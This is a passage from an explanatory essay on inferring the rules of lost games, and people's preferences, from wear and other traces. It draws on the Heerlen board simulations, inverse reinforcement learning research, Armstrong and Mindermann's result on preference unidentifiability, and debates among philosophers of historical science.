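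Such an experiment, with many repeated moves of glass counters on a piece of Norroy limestone, could change how the stone is interpreted. It could show whether wear deepens steadily with use or levels off once the surface is smooth, in which case a line with 500 moves could look much the same as one with 5,000. It could also show whether players lift their counters over some lines and slide them along others. Archaeologists could also use blind tests, as they have for other objects, to measure how reliably specialists read the marks.

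*Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, by Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, models both parts of the calculation for a simpler trace, a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor of a room. Participants looked at a plan of the room and judged which door someone had used and which corner they were heading for. The model multiplies the probability that a person with a given goal takes a path by the probability that the path leaves the crumbs where they are. The second probability assumes that the person was equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the path. Across 23 rooms, the model's answers correlated at 0.94 with the average judgements of 40 participants, including in cases where the crumbs fitted several doors or goals. The Heerlen study's game-playing programs provide a version of the first part, but the study has nothing as explicit for the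 second.

### Learning from a single state

A summary can be even smaller. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) tried to infer what a person wants from the state of a room at one moment, without observing any of the person's actions. They describe this as an instance of IRL from summary data. In effect, σ drops everything except the last state.

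In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have broken this one by now, so the robot infers that it should go round it. The method considers every sequence of actions that could have led to the observed room, weights each by how probable it is for a noisily rational Alice with given preferences, and looks for the preferences that make the room most probable. In the test, the robot reached the door without breaking the vase.

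The robot can use the same reasoning to infer tasks. In another small simulated world, Alice's basket was empty at the start and later held two apples, and the robot inferred that it should pick apples. It also had to separate what Alice did from what would have happened anyway. A toy train that ran by itself kept changing position, and the robot correctly concluded that Alice had no preference about where it was.

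Shah and colleagues added a world in which the train needs batteries. At first there are two spare batteries, and later there is one and the train is running. Alice may want the train to run, or she may want to get rid of batteries. Shah and colleagues call these preferences "nearly indistinguishable", and the method assigned some weight to both. The robot still did the right thing, because putting a battery in the train satisfies both preferences in this world. If there were also a bin, the two preferences would lead to different actions.

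In another version of the experiment, the vase was in a different part of the room, and no sensible path from Alice's starting corner to her goal went near it. An intact object is evidence of care only if the person had a real chance to damage it, so the robot learned almost nothing about whether Alice cared about the vase, and broke it on the way to its own goal.

This result depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. The robot did better when Shah and colleagues told it only that she might have started anywhere. It then considered paths on which she would have met the vase, and it went round the vase, although her actual behaviour was no more informative than before.

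How long Alice had been active also matters. When the robot assumed a longer time than the true one, it was still good at inferring what to avoid, because a vase that survives for longer is stronger evidence of care. It got worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picks only two apples in a hundred steps seems not to want apples much. Archaeologists have the same difficulty, because an unworn line means much more after ten thousand games than after ten, and nobody knows how many games were played on the Heerlen stone.

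*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) contains the closest example to a game board. A robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a pristine carpet. It can infer from the carpet's condition that people deliberately kept off it, and that it should too. This is a good inference if people regularly passed that way, could have crossed the carpet and would have marked it. If someone laid the carpet yesterday, its condition shows nothing. Jeon and colleagues treat such evidence as a choice from a set of options that the observer does not see, and warn that the observer may get the set wrong. Similarly, the centre line on the two-route board may be unworn because players never had the option of using it.

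### What followed, to 2026

These early demonstrations used tiny worlds, and Shah and colleagues gave the robot a full description of how each world worked and which features might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues moved to simulated bodies with many joints, which have too many possible pasts to list. They trained neural networks to run the simulation backwards from the observed state and generate plausible pasts.

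The method learned to balance a simulated "cheetah" fairly well from a single state in which it was moving slowly forward on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. It had more trouble with jumping, because one moment in mid-air gives little information about the rest of the jump. Given one observed state of running backwards, it scored 5,730, against 13,361 for a program trained on the true reward. A much cruder method, which rewarded the cheetah for staying similar to the observed state, scored 12,443. The states included the speed of every joint, so they contained more information about motion than a photograph would, let alone a worn stone.

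Lindner and colleagues point out that a messy room does not show that its owner likes mess, since the owner may have been too busy to tidy up. They also assume that one person produced the observed state, whereas in most places many people act at once. A blocking game is an extreme case, because two players with opposite aims produce the wear together.

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to infer a goal from one position using far fewer simulated journeys. The earlier approach was to simulate many journeys and discard those that missed the position, which is ABC with no tolerance for error. The paper reports that this took over 300,000 simulated journeys per goal on a grid of fewer than 49 cells. Its own method starts from the observed position and traces possible journeys backwards, as graphics software traces light from the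 camera back to the lamp, and it got comparable results from ten. The method would be hard to use on a worn board because it needs a definite position to start from, and wear is a blend of thousands of positions.

More recent robotics research often combines the state of a room with direct observation. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a robot has to put new objects where the user would want them, using the room's present arrangement and earlier observations of the user arranging things. The earlier observations help supply information that a single state lacks. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) presents a test of 290 household preferences, some of which concern only order, such as cleaning a surface before putting things on it. A robot could learn this preference by watching someone, but not from a count of how often the person cleaned and how often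 they put things down.

By 2026, researchers were also asking general-purpose AI models to read traces directly. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) tests whether models can use leftover heat and ultraviolet signals to describe what someone did 30 seconds earlier, when an ordinary image no longer shows the event. The strongest models tested, since replaced by a newer generation, could connect heat marks to a description of the event, while weaker ones struggled to name the materials involved. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning published in October, has a separate category for inferring past events from visible traces. These models are far easier to apply because nobody has to write down σ. But one plausible description of the past does not show how many other pasts would have left the same marks.

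### Why better analysis cannot recover what the trace has lost

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a source of data as a function *f* that takes a reward function and returns what an observer would see with unlimited data. If two reward functions *R*₁ and *R*₂ give the same output, no method can distinguish them from that data. They call *f* no more ambiguous than another source *g* if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). Any pair of reward functions that cannot be distinguished using *f* then cannot be distinguished using *g* either, and there may be other pairs that only *f* can distinguish.

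Their Proposition 2.3 concerns data computed from other data. If there is a function *h* such that *g*(*R*) = *h*(*f*(*R*)) for every reward function *R*, then *f* is no more ambiguous than *g*. This is because if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), applying *h* to both sides gives *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂).

For a game board, let *f* give the players' behaviour and let *h* be the process that turns behaviour into wear. The wear is then at least as ambiguous as the behaviour. The proof doesn't require *R* to be a reward function, so the same holds for rulesets. It also holds for each further step, from the wear to a depth map and from the depth map to a verdict on six criteria. A better program may infer more from the wear, but no program can use it to distinguish two rulesets that lead to identical play.

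A trace can be as informative as a complete record of the behaviour. Suppose the finder of the two-route board knows that all the players are alike, with β = 1, and wants to infer only the extra cost of the centre line. One centre trip for every nine edge trips gives *c* = 1 + ln 9, or about 3.2, and a complete list of trips would give the same answer. If the finder allows for a mixed group of players, the same tally fits different histories that the complete list would distinguish. The amount lost therefore depends on both the stone and the possibilities the finder considers.

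The proposition also requires that the wear depend on the rules only through the behaviour that *f* describes. If *f* is a list of moves, a real board does not quite meet this condition. The width of a smoothed zone may partly reflect the size of the counters, which a list of moves would leave out. If two games produced the same list of moves but used counters of different sizes, the wear could help to distinguish them.

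Ambiguity does not always matter. Skalse and colleagues ask whether the remaining candidates differ in a way that affects the intended use. Both explanations of the missing battery led the robot to act correctly. A museum that wants visitors to enjoy a game that fits the stone can choose any playable candidate, but that is not enough for a historian who wants to know which game people played in Coriovallum.

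### Whether other traces survive

Proposition 2.3 applies to one trace and whatever people compute from it. It does not rule out other traces of the same events, and philosophers disagree about how many to expect.

The philosopher of science Carol Cleland is optimistic about what traces can reveal. In papers from 2001 and 2002, she built on David Lewis's idea that an event usually leaves many more effects than anyone would need to work out that it happened. When a ball breaks a window, a small part of the scattered glass is enough to show that the window broke, but someone who wanted to hide the event would have to deal with every splinter. Because of this asymmetry, historical scientists can compare rival explanations by looking for a "smoking gun", a trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. Cleland concluded that historical science is not inferior to experimental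 science, since each takes advantage of a different side of the asymmetry.

Derek Turner replied in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science* (2005) that this conclusion does not follow. Even if the present contains enough information to determine the past in principle, scientists may be unable to tell what happened because the effects are too scattered or faint to use. Scientists also know a good deal about processes that destroy evidence, such as decay and erosion, so they often have positive reason to think they cannot answer a particular question. Unlike an experimenter, who can set up a new test to separate two theories, someone studying the past has to rely on the evidence that remains.

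Turner's own best-known example shows the danger of declaring information lost too early. In *Making Prehistory* (2007), he used dinosaur colours as a case of lost information. Three years later, palaeontologists inferred the colours of some feathered dinosaurs from microscopic pigment structures in fossils, evidence that nobody had previously known how to read. One such success doesn't refute Turner's general argument, because better microscopes can't recover evidence that no longer exists.

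Cleland's optimism is probably reasonable about what kind of game people played, because many people played it in many places, and any of them might have left a board, a set of counters or a written remark. It is much less reasonable about a single game on the Heerlen stone. Abrasion removes the surface, so each game also wore away some of the marks left by earlier games. Unless someone wrote down the moves, their order was probably lost as soon as the players forgot it.

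## How the choice of candidate rules shapes the answer

Crist and colleagues had two programs play 130 configurations on the lines of the Heerlen stone, then compared the results with the wear to sort the configurations into those that fit and those that did not. If people in Coriovallum played a game that was not among the 130, the simulations could not have found it, so the answer depends heavily on how the team made its list.

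### Games built from parts

Ludii, the program that ran the simulations, describes each game as a structure of ludemes, which *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (Browne, 2018) defines as "conceptual units of game-related information". Ludii's *Writing .lud Descriptions* defines tic-tac-toe with only a handful of ludemes: two players, a three-by-three board, discs for one player and crosses for the other, a move that adds a piece to an empty site, and an ending in which a line of three wins. Changing the game to four in a row on a five-by-five board requires changing only two numbers. An older game description language, developed at Stanford, spells out the rows, columns and diagonals in logical statements, and Browne notes that the same change there would mean rewriting much of the code.

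Variants are easy to make this way, which helps explain how a few documented games could become 130 configurations. The language also limits which rules a candidate can contain. Its vocabulary comes directly from the program's code, according to *Ludii General Game System for Modeling, Analyzing, and Designing Board Games*, so a candidate cannot include a rule that needs a new component until a programmer writes that component.

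The team's search for European games on small boards narrowed the list much further. Relaxing the size limit for blocking games alone was a reasonable way to get enough of them to test, but it also gave the list a larger share of the type that eventually won.

*Foundations of Digital Archæoludology* (Browne, Soemers and colleagues, 2019) includes a classification by the games historian Thierry Depaulis that divides board games of pure skill into nine kinds, including blocking games, alignment games, games of territory and several sorts of capturing game. The Heerlen candidates belong to only two of these kinds, blocking and alignment. Some of the others would hardly fit on so small a board, but a small capturing game would. The study's results can support blocking over alignment, but not over capturing, because it simulated no capturing games.

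### Nine out of nine

All nine configurations that matched the wear are blocking games, which sounds like a unanimous verdict. But 112 of the 130 candidates were variations on haretavl, so at least 112 were blocking games to begin with. Suppose the criteria had nothing to do with the type of game and passed nine configurations at random. The first has a 112 in 130 chance of being a blocking game, the second 111 in 129, and so on:

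112/130 × 111/129 × … × 104/122 ≈ 0.25

A clean sweep would happen about one time in four, or more often if some of the other 18 are also blocking games. Crist and colleagues name several blocking games besides haretavl among their sources. Their article does not divide the 18 by type, but anyone could count the blocking games in the data they released.

| Blocking games among the 130 | Chance that nine random survivors are all blocking games |
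|---|---|
| 65 | 0.15% |
| 112 | 25% |
| 121 | 51% |

With equal numbers of the two types, a clean sweep would have been hard to put down to chance.

The 25% is the chance of a clean sweep if the type of game makes no difference, not the probability that the result is a fluke. If only blocking games can pass, a clean sweep is certain. Seeing one therefore favours that idea over no difference by a factor of at most four, as two heads in a row favour a two-headed coin over a fair one.

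Even the factor of four assumes that the nine results are independent, but the configurations are closely related. Crist called them "all variations of this same kind of blocking game", a remark repeated in Smithsonian magazine. Pieces will often move along the same lines in two configurations that differ only in who moves first, so if one passes, the other probably will. If the nine amount to three independent results, the chance that all nine pass rises to 64%.

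The alignment games may also have failed for a shared reason. Perhaps players trying to get three in a row keep crossing the middle of the board, whereas the centre line of the stone has little wear. That kind of explanation would be better evidence than any count of failed games, because it would also apply to alignment games that nobody simulated. The article does not report which criteria each simulated alignment game failed.

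None of this affects the argument that the stone was a game board, which rests on the stone's wear and shape. It also doesn't affect comparisons among the blocking games. At least 103 of the 112 haretavl variants failed, so the criteria do separate some blocking games from others. Seven of the nine configurations that passed have four pieces against two. If such configurations were a small share of the 130, that pattern is more informative than the fact that all nine are blocking games.

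### "It will always find game rules"

A simple example shows why Soemers made this remark about Ludii to Maastricht University. Almost any set of points joined by lines can be the board for a game in which each player has two pieces, slides them to neighbouring empty points, and loses when unable to move. The game may be terrible, but it would work even on a map of the London Underground. The existence of rules for the Heerlen lines is therefore no evidence that anyone played on them.

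Matching the wear is harder, since 121 of the 130 configurations failed to do it. But 130 is a lot of attempts, and a long enough list of configurations will include matches for many different patterns of wear. The article reports no control for this, such as inventing other patterns, like a busy centre line with untouched diagonals, and testing the same 130 configurations against them with equivalent criteria. If most of the invented patterns also had about nine matches, the nine for the real stone would be weak evidence about the game's rules.

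Soemers also said that Ludii picked out a few variants "enjoyable for humans to play" before the researchers considered the wear. The article does not describe this step and says only that the favoured game is playable.

### Whether a good game is a likelier one

Cameron Browne, who led the project that produced Ludii, thinks enjoyment should count. If a ruleset is flawed or unlikely to interest anyone, he argues, people probably did not play that way. He says in Maastricht University's *Rules to these ancient games seemed lost forever* that historians' reconstructions are often historically plausible but not very interesting to play. Programs can play a game against themselves many times to detect some faults, such as one side winning too often, most games being draws, or games ending too soon or lasting too long. Strategic depth is harder to measure. Browne borrows the idea of a ladder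 of strategies, in which a beginner can see a few simple strategies immediately and finds better ones with practice.

His best examples are games whose rules seemed bad because they had been recorded or translated wrongly. In 1732 the naturalist Carl Linnaeus saw people in Lapland playing tablut, a relative of the Viking game hnefatafl, and noted the rules in Latin. The English translation of 1811 turned "likewise the king" into "except the king", which greatly favoured the king's side. A reconstruction of hnefatafl based on this translation was standard for many years. In the Maori game mu torere, at least two historians left out a starting rule that looked trivial, but without it either player can win on the first move. A few simulated games would have revealed both errors.

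But people do play bad games. The Danish hare game of 1860, in which the hounds apparently cannot win, may be one of them. Browne and colleagues accept that people may well have played games with strong biases, and they use the measures of quality to identify what needs another look. Snakes and Ladders involves no decisions, so it has no strategic depth, yet it was influential enough for them to include it in a study of strategy games. It taught morals, some war games may have trained generals, and at some gatherings the betting mattered more than the game.

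Playability is therefore more useful for finding errors in a game we partly know than for choosing between candidate rulesets for an unknown one. Tablut's rules could be checked against a Latin text. The Heerlen stone has no such text, so a lopsided ruleset for it might be a wrong guess or an accurate reconstruction of a lopsided game.

The other common test is historical plausibility, or how likely a rule is for its time and place. Depaulis suggests judging this from other games of the period, from religion (people often associated dice with divination) and from the settings in which people played. This helps to keep out anachronisms, but it also favours games that resemble the ones people happened to record. For blocking games, the full rules come from more than a thousand years after the stone.

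A Bronze Age set from Shahr-i Sokhta in Iran shows both tests in use. Excavators found the board in a grave in 1977 with 27 pieces and four dice. The computer scientist Sam Jelveh and the archaeologist Hossein Moradi proposed rules for it, mainly by analogy with the Royal Game of Ur, a race game on a similar board. Their rules use every piece, twenty as runners and the others as safe houses or blockers. According to ScienceAlert, 50 modern players tried the game and rated it well for originality and for how much they wanted to play again.

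The ratings show that the rules make a decent game for people today, and originality is an odd quality to want in a reconstruction. The historical case for the rules rests mostly on the analogy with Ur. The rules for Ur come from tablets of 177–176 BC, more than two thousand years after the Shahr-i Sokhta set was buried. Jelveh and Moradi claim only that their rules "propose how the game might have been played".

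At Poprad in Slovakia, there is much less evidence for the two tests to use. Archaeologists opened the tomb of a Germanic chieftain who died around AD 375 and found part of a wooden board with a grid of squares. Browne and colleagues count six glass pieces, five black and one white. The pieces come in two sizes, which may mean two kinds of piece or just uneven manufacture. The size of the board is also uncertain. Browne gives 17 × 15 or 17 × 16 squares, while Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Poprad Game* gives 17 × 17 or 17 × 18.

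The games historian Ulrich Schädler, who has studied the board, compares the problem to finding a Monopoly board with a few street cards and two tokens. He says in Atlas Obscura's *The Impossible Task of Reconstructing the Rules to an Ancient Board Game* that it is absurd to think anyone could recover all the rules from that. Browne hopes Ludii could make the task seem possible by searching for rulesets that suit the equipment, the period and the players.

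Both could be right, because they have different tasks in mind. Ludii could probably find many good games for the Poprad board, but their quality would not show which one the chieftain knew. Browne and colleagues themselves aim for a range of plausible rulesets for each game, with estimates of quality and authenticity, rather than a single correct ruleset. Schädler doubts that a single correct ruleset existed even for *latrunculi*, a war game played from Britain to Egypt.

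### A Roman game that archaeologists may have invented

The most common design scratched into the paving of Roman towns is a wheel, a circle with four lines crossing at its centre. Many museums present it as the board for round merels, a circular version of three men's morris, and shops sell copies. *Encore sur la « marelle ronde »* (Schädler 2018) traces this interpretation to archaeologists working around 1900. In 1918 Carl Blümlein adapted rules for the game from a proposal for the square version. By 1927 another scholar was calling round merels the only ancient game of counters whose rules had survived.

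In Blümlein's game, each player places three counters on the wheel's nine points and then slides them along the lines, trying to get three in a row through the centre. These rules do not work because, according to the University of Fribourg's *Circular three men's morris*, players can easily block an opponent's counters on the circle and force the opponent to give up the centre. Taking the centre is therefore a disadvantage, and if both players avoid it, nobody can win. Florian Heimann published an analysis of this flaw in 2014, almost a century after Blümlein.

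Schädler adds that no source describes a circular version of merels, and that some wheels in the Basilica Julia in Rome are 70 to 120 cm across, far too large for a game of lining up three small counters. He thinks the wheels had several uses. A mosaic in Sicily shows a boy throwing discs into a divided circle, so some wheels were probably targets. Others marked a person's place, such as one at Philippi with an inscription naming John the butcher. Some appear beside prayers and slogans and may have been symbols of good luck. Schädler concludes that scholars should abandon the idea of round merels for good.

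Schädler uses playability as evidence against a game. This is a stronger use than Browne's, because it is harder to explain why people would keep playing a game that cannot work than why they would play a dull one. But this argument counts only against Blümlein's rules. A designer could add a rule to prevent the deadlock, though there would be no better evidence for the repaired game than for the original.

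Browne and colleagues warn that a plausible ruleset that plays well does not show that anyone used the object for a game. They report that Depaulis once sent the game designer Fred Horn a picture of some graffiti. Horn chose to read the graffiti as a board and designed rules for it.

Mistakes of this kind can also get into the list of candidates. The Ludii database has an entry for round merels, and Ludii Portal's *Evidence for Round Merels* lists one piece of evidence, a wheel in the paving at Aphrodisias. The entry's rules field contains only "Circle with eight radii".

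### Features and priors in inverse reinforcement learning

In IRL the list of candidates is usually infinite, but the investigator still draws its boundaries. Most methods describe each situation by a few features and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

R = *w*₁ × *f*₁ + *w*₂ × *f*₂ + …

The investigator chooses the features *f*, and the method finds the weights *w*. In the study of routes on Google Maps, for example, the features included distance and hills. If people also care about something not among the features, the method has to explain their behaviour with the features it has.

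On the two-route board, suppose that β = 1 and that one trip in ten went through the centre. If the finder includes a feature for the centre line, the line's extra cost *c* is about 3.2, as before. If the finder considers only length, every line travelled has the same cost ℓ. The centre route is then worth 10 − ℓ and the edge route 10 − 2ℓ, a difference of ℓ. Setting ℓ to ln(1/9), or about −2.2, fits the wear perfectly, with one centre trip for every nine edge trips. But because this cost is negative, the finder concludes that players enjoy long journeys and would take an even longer route if there were one.

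Adding features causes the opposite problem, because several explanations can then fit the same wear. Players might dislike the centre or like the edge, so let each edge line add *e* to the value of a trip. The centre route is then worth 9 − *c* and the edge route 8 + 2*e*, and the wear determines only the sum *c* + 2*e*, which is about 3.2. That sum fits a dislike of the centre alone (*c* = 3.2, *e* = 0), a liking for the edge alone (*c* = 0, *e* = 1.6), or any mixture of the two that gives the same total.

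A Bayesian investigator chooses among these with a prior, which gives the probability of each reward function before anyone sees the behaviour. If the prior for each number is the same bell curve centred on zero, the most probable pair is *c* = 0.64 and *e* = 1.28. Under another common prior, which favours reward functions with few non-zero weights, the most probable pair is *c* = 0 and *e* = 1.6, which means that players do not mind the centre at all. If the finder had measured the same players' liking for the edge per trip instead of per line, the bell-curve prior would have split the 3.2 equally between the two numbers.

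The answer also depends on how many versions of each type of game are included. If we treat the 130 Heerlen configurations as equally likely beforehand, blocking games start with at least 86% of the probability, only because the team made more versions of them. Dividing the alignment games into more versions would lower that figure without any new evidence about what the Romans played.

### Rules for picking one reward function

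Some methods use a fixed rule to choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour. Ng and Russell used an early version of the maximum-margin rule, which selects the reward function that makes the observed choice beat the next best by the widest gap. Suppose players always go round the edge, and the finder assumes they play optimally. Any *c* above 1 explains this. The gap between the routes is *c* − 1, which grows without limit as *c* grows, so the method needs a ceiling on rewards, and it then sets *c* to that ceiling. Ng and Russell also subtracted a penalty for large rewards. On this board, a weak penalty leaves *c* at the ceiling, and a strong one pushes it down to 1, where the two routes tie. The players' behaviour doesn't determine which of these answers the finder gets. Larger problems constrain the answer more, but the preference for a wide gap still comes from the investigator.

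The maximum-entropy rule starts from averages, such as the average number of lines per trip. Many patterns of behaviour can have the same averages, and the rule selects the one that spreads probability most evenly over the possibilities, which is the one with the highest entropy. Suppose a board has three routes, of one, two and three lines, and the average trip covers two lines. Everyone might take the middle route, or half the players might take the shortest and half the longest. Under the rule, players take each route a third of the time, which implies that they do not care about length. If everyone in fact takes the middle route, they have a strong preference that this inference misses.

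In a simple setting like this one, the maximum-entropy rule gives the same formula as the noisily rational agent, with β absorbed into the weights. The rule avoids assuming more about the behaviour than the averages require, but it does not always single out one reward function. Every pair with *c* + 2*e* ≈ 3.2 predicts the same behaviour, so the rule cannot distinguish disliking the centre from liking the edge.

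### When the truth is not among the candidates

Suppose the real rule on the two-route board was that players threw a die before each trip, crossed the centre on a six, and went round the edge otherwise. Of 100 trips, 17 crossed the centre. The finder has not thought of dice, and compares two noisily rational players with β = 1, one who does not mind the centre (*c* = 0) and one who minds it a lot (*c* = 4).

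The first player would cross on 73% of trips and the second on about 5%. If the finder thought them equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the second are now more than 10²⁵ to 1. Yet the second player would cross 17 or more times in only about one of every 200,000 sets of 100 trips. The finder is almost certain of a bad explanation because the only alternative is much worse, and more trips would usually increase that certainty.

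Testing whether the best candidate fits well, and not only better than the others, would catch this mistake. The Heerlen criteria are such a test, since all 130 configurations could have failed them, but they are coarse and so let through more wrong candidates than a finer test would.

A flexible set of candidates can hide the mistake completely. If the finder lets *c* take any value, *c* ≈ 2.6 predicts exactly 17 crossings in 100 trips. The wear on the original board then fits both the finder's model and the die, however many trips players made. The two would differ on a new board whose edge route has three lines instead of two. The finder's model predicts that players will cross the centre on 36% of trips there, because going round is more tiresome, but with the die they will still cross on one trip in six.

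## What must be assumed about the players

A ruleset fixes which moves are legal and who wins, but the wear comes from the moves that players choose. Suppose that players on the two-route board do not mind the centre line (*c* = 0). If they always take the best option, they always go through the centre, and only the centre line wears. If they choose at random (β = 0), they take the two routes equally often, and all three lines wear equally. The rules and preferences are the same in both cases, so predicting wear from a ruleset, or inferring a ruleset from wear, requires some account of how players choose.

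A player's planner is whatever turns the player's aims into moves, including skill, habits and biases. A computer player's planner is a program that anyone can read, but researchers have to assume a planner for the people of Coriovallum.

### The players in the Heerlen simulations

Crist and colleagues used alpha-beta programs, which approximate optimal play, and they list this among the uncertainties of their result. They argue that people can play well in small, short games, so the gap between human and simulated play should be narrower there than in larger games. This is partly reasonable, since most adults soon stop losing at tic-tac-toe, but the gap could still be wide enough to change which lines wear. Games between people under the candidate rules would have measured the gap, but the article reports none.

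Even perfect play leaves many choices open. In a small game, four different moves may all keep a draw, and a program needs a rule from its programmer to choose between them. A person in the same position might set a trap or repeat an old favourite. If a game contains many positions like this, the wear on its board depends on how players choose between equally good moves, so assuming optimal play is not enough to predict it.

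The team's other concession is that people also play for fun and under social pressure. The game's small size doesn't solve this problem, because fun and social pressure affect what players want rather than how well they play. Someone who is winning easily may prolong the game to enjoy it, and every extra move adds to the wear on the board.

Habit also affects how people play. Crist and colleagues cite psychological research on chess, going back to the 1940s, that found people often prefer familiar positions and sequences of moves to their mirror images. Realigning the simulated games allows for such preferences, as it does for handedness and seating, but only when they don't make the play worse, because a reflected game is exactly as well played as the original. The simulations don't include players who follow a habit even when it is a mistake, such as always advancing the right-hand piece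 first.

A fairly easy check would be to repeat the simulations with worse players, such as programs that look only two moves ahead or blunder one move in ten. If the same nine configurations matched the wear, the choice of player would matter much less. If some alignment games matched when played badly, the case for blocking games would depend on how well the Romans played.

### Skill and preference can leave the same wear

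On the two-route board, players made one centre trip for every nine edge trips. For a noisily rational player, the ratio of centre trips to edge trips is exp(β × ((9 − *c*) − 8)), or exp(−β(*c* − 1)). Setting this equal to 1/9 gives

β(*c* − 1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The wear determines only this product. The figure of 3.2 for *c* in earlier calculations depends on assuming that β = 1, and other values of β give other values of *c*.

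| Reliability, β | Extra cost of the centre line, *c* | Value of the centre route, 9 − *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 9.8 | −0.8 |

A player with β = 1 chooses fairly reliably and moderately dislikes the centre. A player with β = 0.25 is careless and dislikes the centre enough to prefer leaving the piece where it is to crossing, but still crosses one time in ten. More boards would measure the 2.2 more precisely but would not distinguish these two players. They would differ in how often they left the piece alone, which leaves no mark on the board, and in what they did if the edge route were closed.

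For every positive β, *c* is greater than 1, so the players prefer to go round. If β can be negative, even that conclusion fails. A player with β = −1 picks worse options more often than better ones, and the same wear then gives a *c* of about −1.2, which means the player likes the centre. The wear doesn't rule this out, although it sounds absurd.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state the problem in its most general form, describing a person by a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. The planner takes the reward function as input and produces a policy, π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. They consider the best case for the observer, who already knows the whole policy and the environment, and ask which pairs of planner and reward function would produce that policy.

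The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* for which *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any account of what the person wants.

This is worse than the usual ambiguity in IRL, which an observer can often reduce by watching the same agent in more environments. Here more watching may not help, because a suitable planner can fit the new behaviour too. The ambiguity is also a serious problem for anyone building a machine to help people. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever such a machine does, its policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that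 fits the person's behaviour.

Most of the paper explains why preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem the theorem raises. That preference is the natural response, because the theorem on its own is easy to dismiss. A planner that ignores its goal is a contrived explanation, much like a rule that sends pieces down each line in exact proportion to its wear.

### Why simplicity does not help

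Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. A simplicity prior gives more probability to things with shorter programs, typically halving the probability for each extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs that fit any given policy.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for a board game |
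|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | The players want nothing and move by rote |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | The players want to make exactly the moves they make, for their own sake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other | The players hate every move they make and always pick what they hate |

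All three degenerate pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any pair that fits the policy can generate it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each degenerate pair adds only a few lines of code to the policy.

An account that people would recognise as true is probably longer, because it has to describe real human failings in detail. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include such facts. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational, so choosing one account takes information that the policy does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about length as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

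A planner *p* with reward *R* provably produces the same policy as the reversed pair (−*p*, −*R*). The planner −*p* pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, so the two minus signs cancel. Imagine two people playing a blocking game, each trying to leave the other without a move. Now imagine two others who each want to be blocked, but who play so badly that they always choose the move that best avoids it. Both pairs make the same moves in the same order and leave the same wear on the board. The descriptions differ by only two minus signs, so they are almost equally simple, and a thousand more games would not help us choose between them.

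Someone who watched for an evening could probably tell draughts from giveaway draughts, but only by assuming that the players had some skill at the game they were playing.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar constructions work if the measure also counts a program's running time. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex. This would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but probably not others that divide the complexity more evenly.

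### Which assumptions would restore an answer

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the true pair of planner and reward function, and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest reward, take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition. The theorem would not apply to the invented language, but its designer would already need to know what people want.

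Two pairs that are "almost equally simple" can still have very different prior probabilities. If the reversed pair needed ten more bits than the true one, a simplicity prior would favour the true pair by about a thousand to one. The theorem allows a gap of that size in either direction. But such a preference would come from how the description language handles minus signs, which is a poor reason to believe anything about human goals.

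The theorems also apply only to evidence about behaviour. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want Bob to win because she is attracted to him, and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has the better hand. Her call fits both explanations, but if Alice were a computer program, someone could look inside it to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a lost game, a text about what the players were trying to do might also help distinguish between explanations.

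Without such evidence, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some such assumptions.

We can infer a lot from a game board with quite a weak assumption about the players. If we assume that they are better than chance at getting what they want, β is positive, and the wear on the two-route board shows that *c* is greater than 1. If we also assume that β lies between 0.5 and 2, *c* lies between 2.1 and 5.4. To get a single figure for *c*, we would have to assume a single figure for β, which is much harder to defend for players nobody has met. The Heerlen result requires an assumption of intermediate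 strength, that the players are good enough to use the same lines as the programs, though not necessarily perfect.

### Modelling particular mistakes

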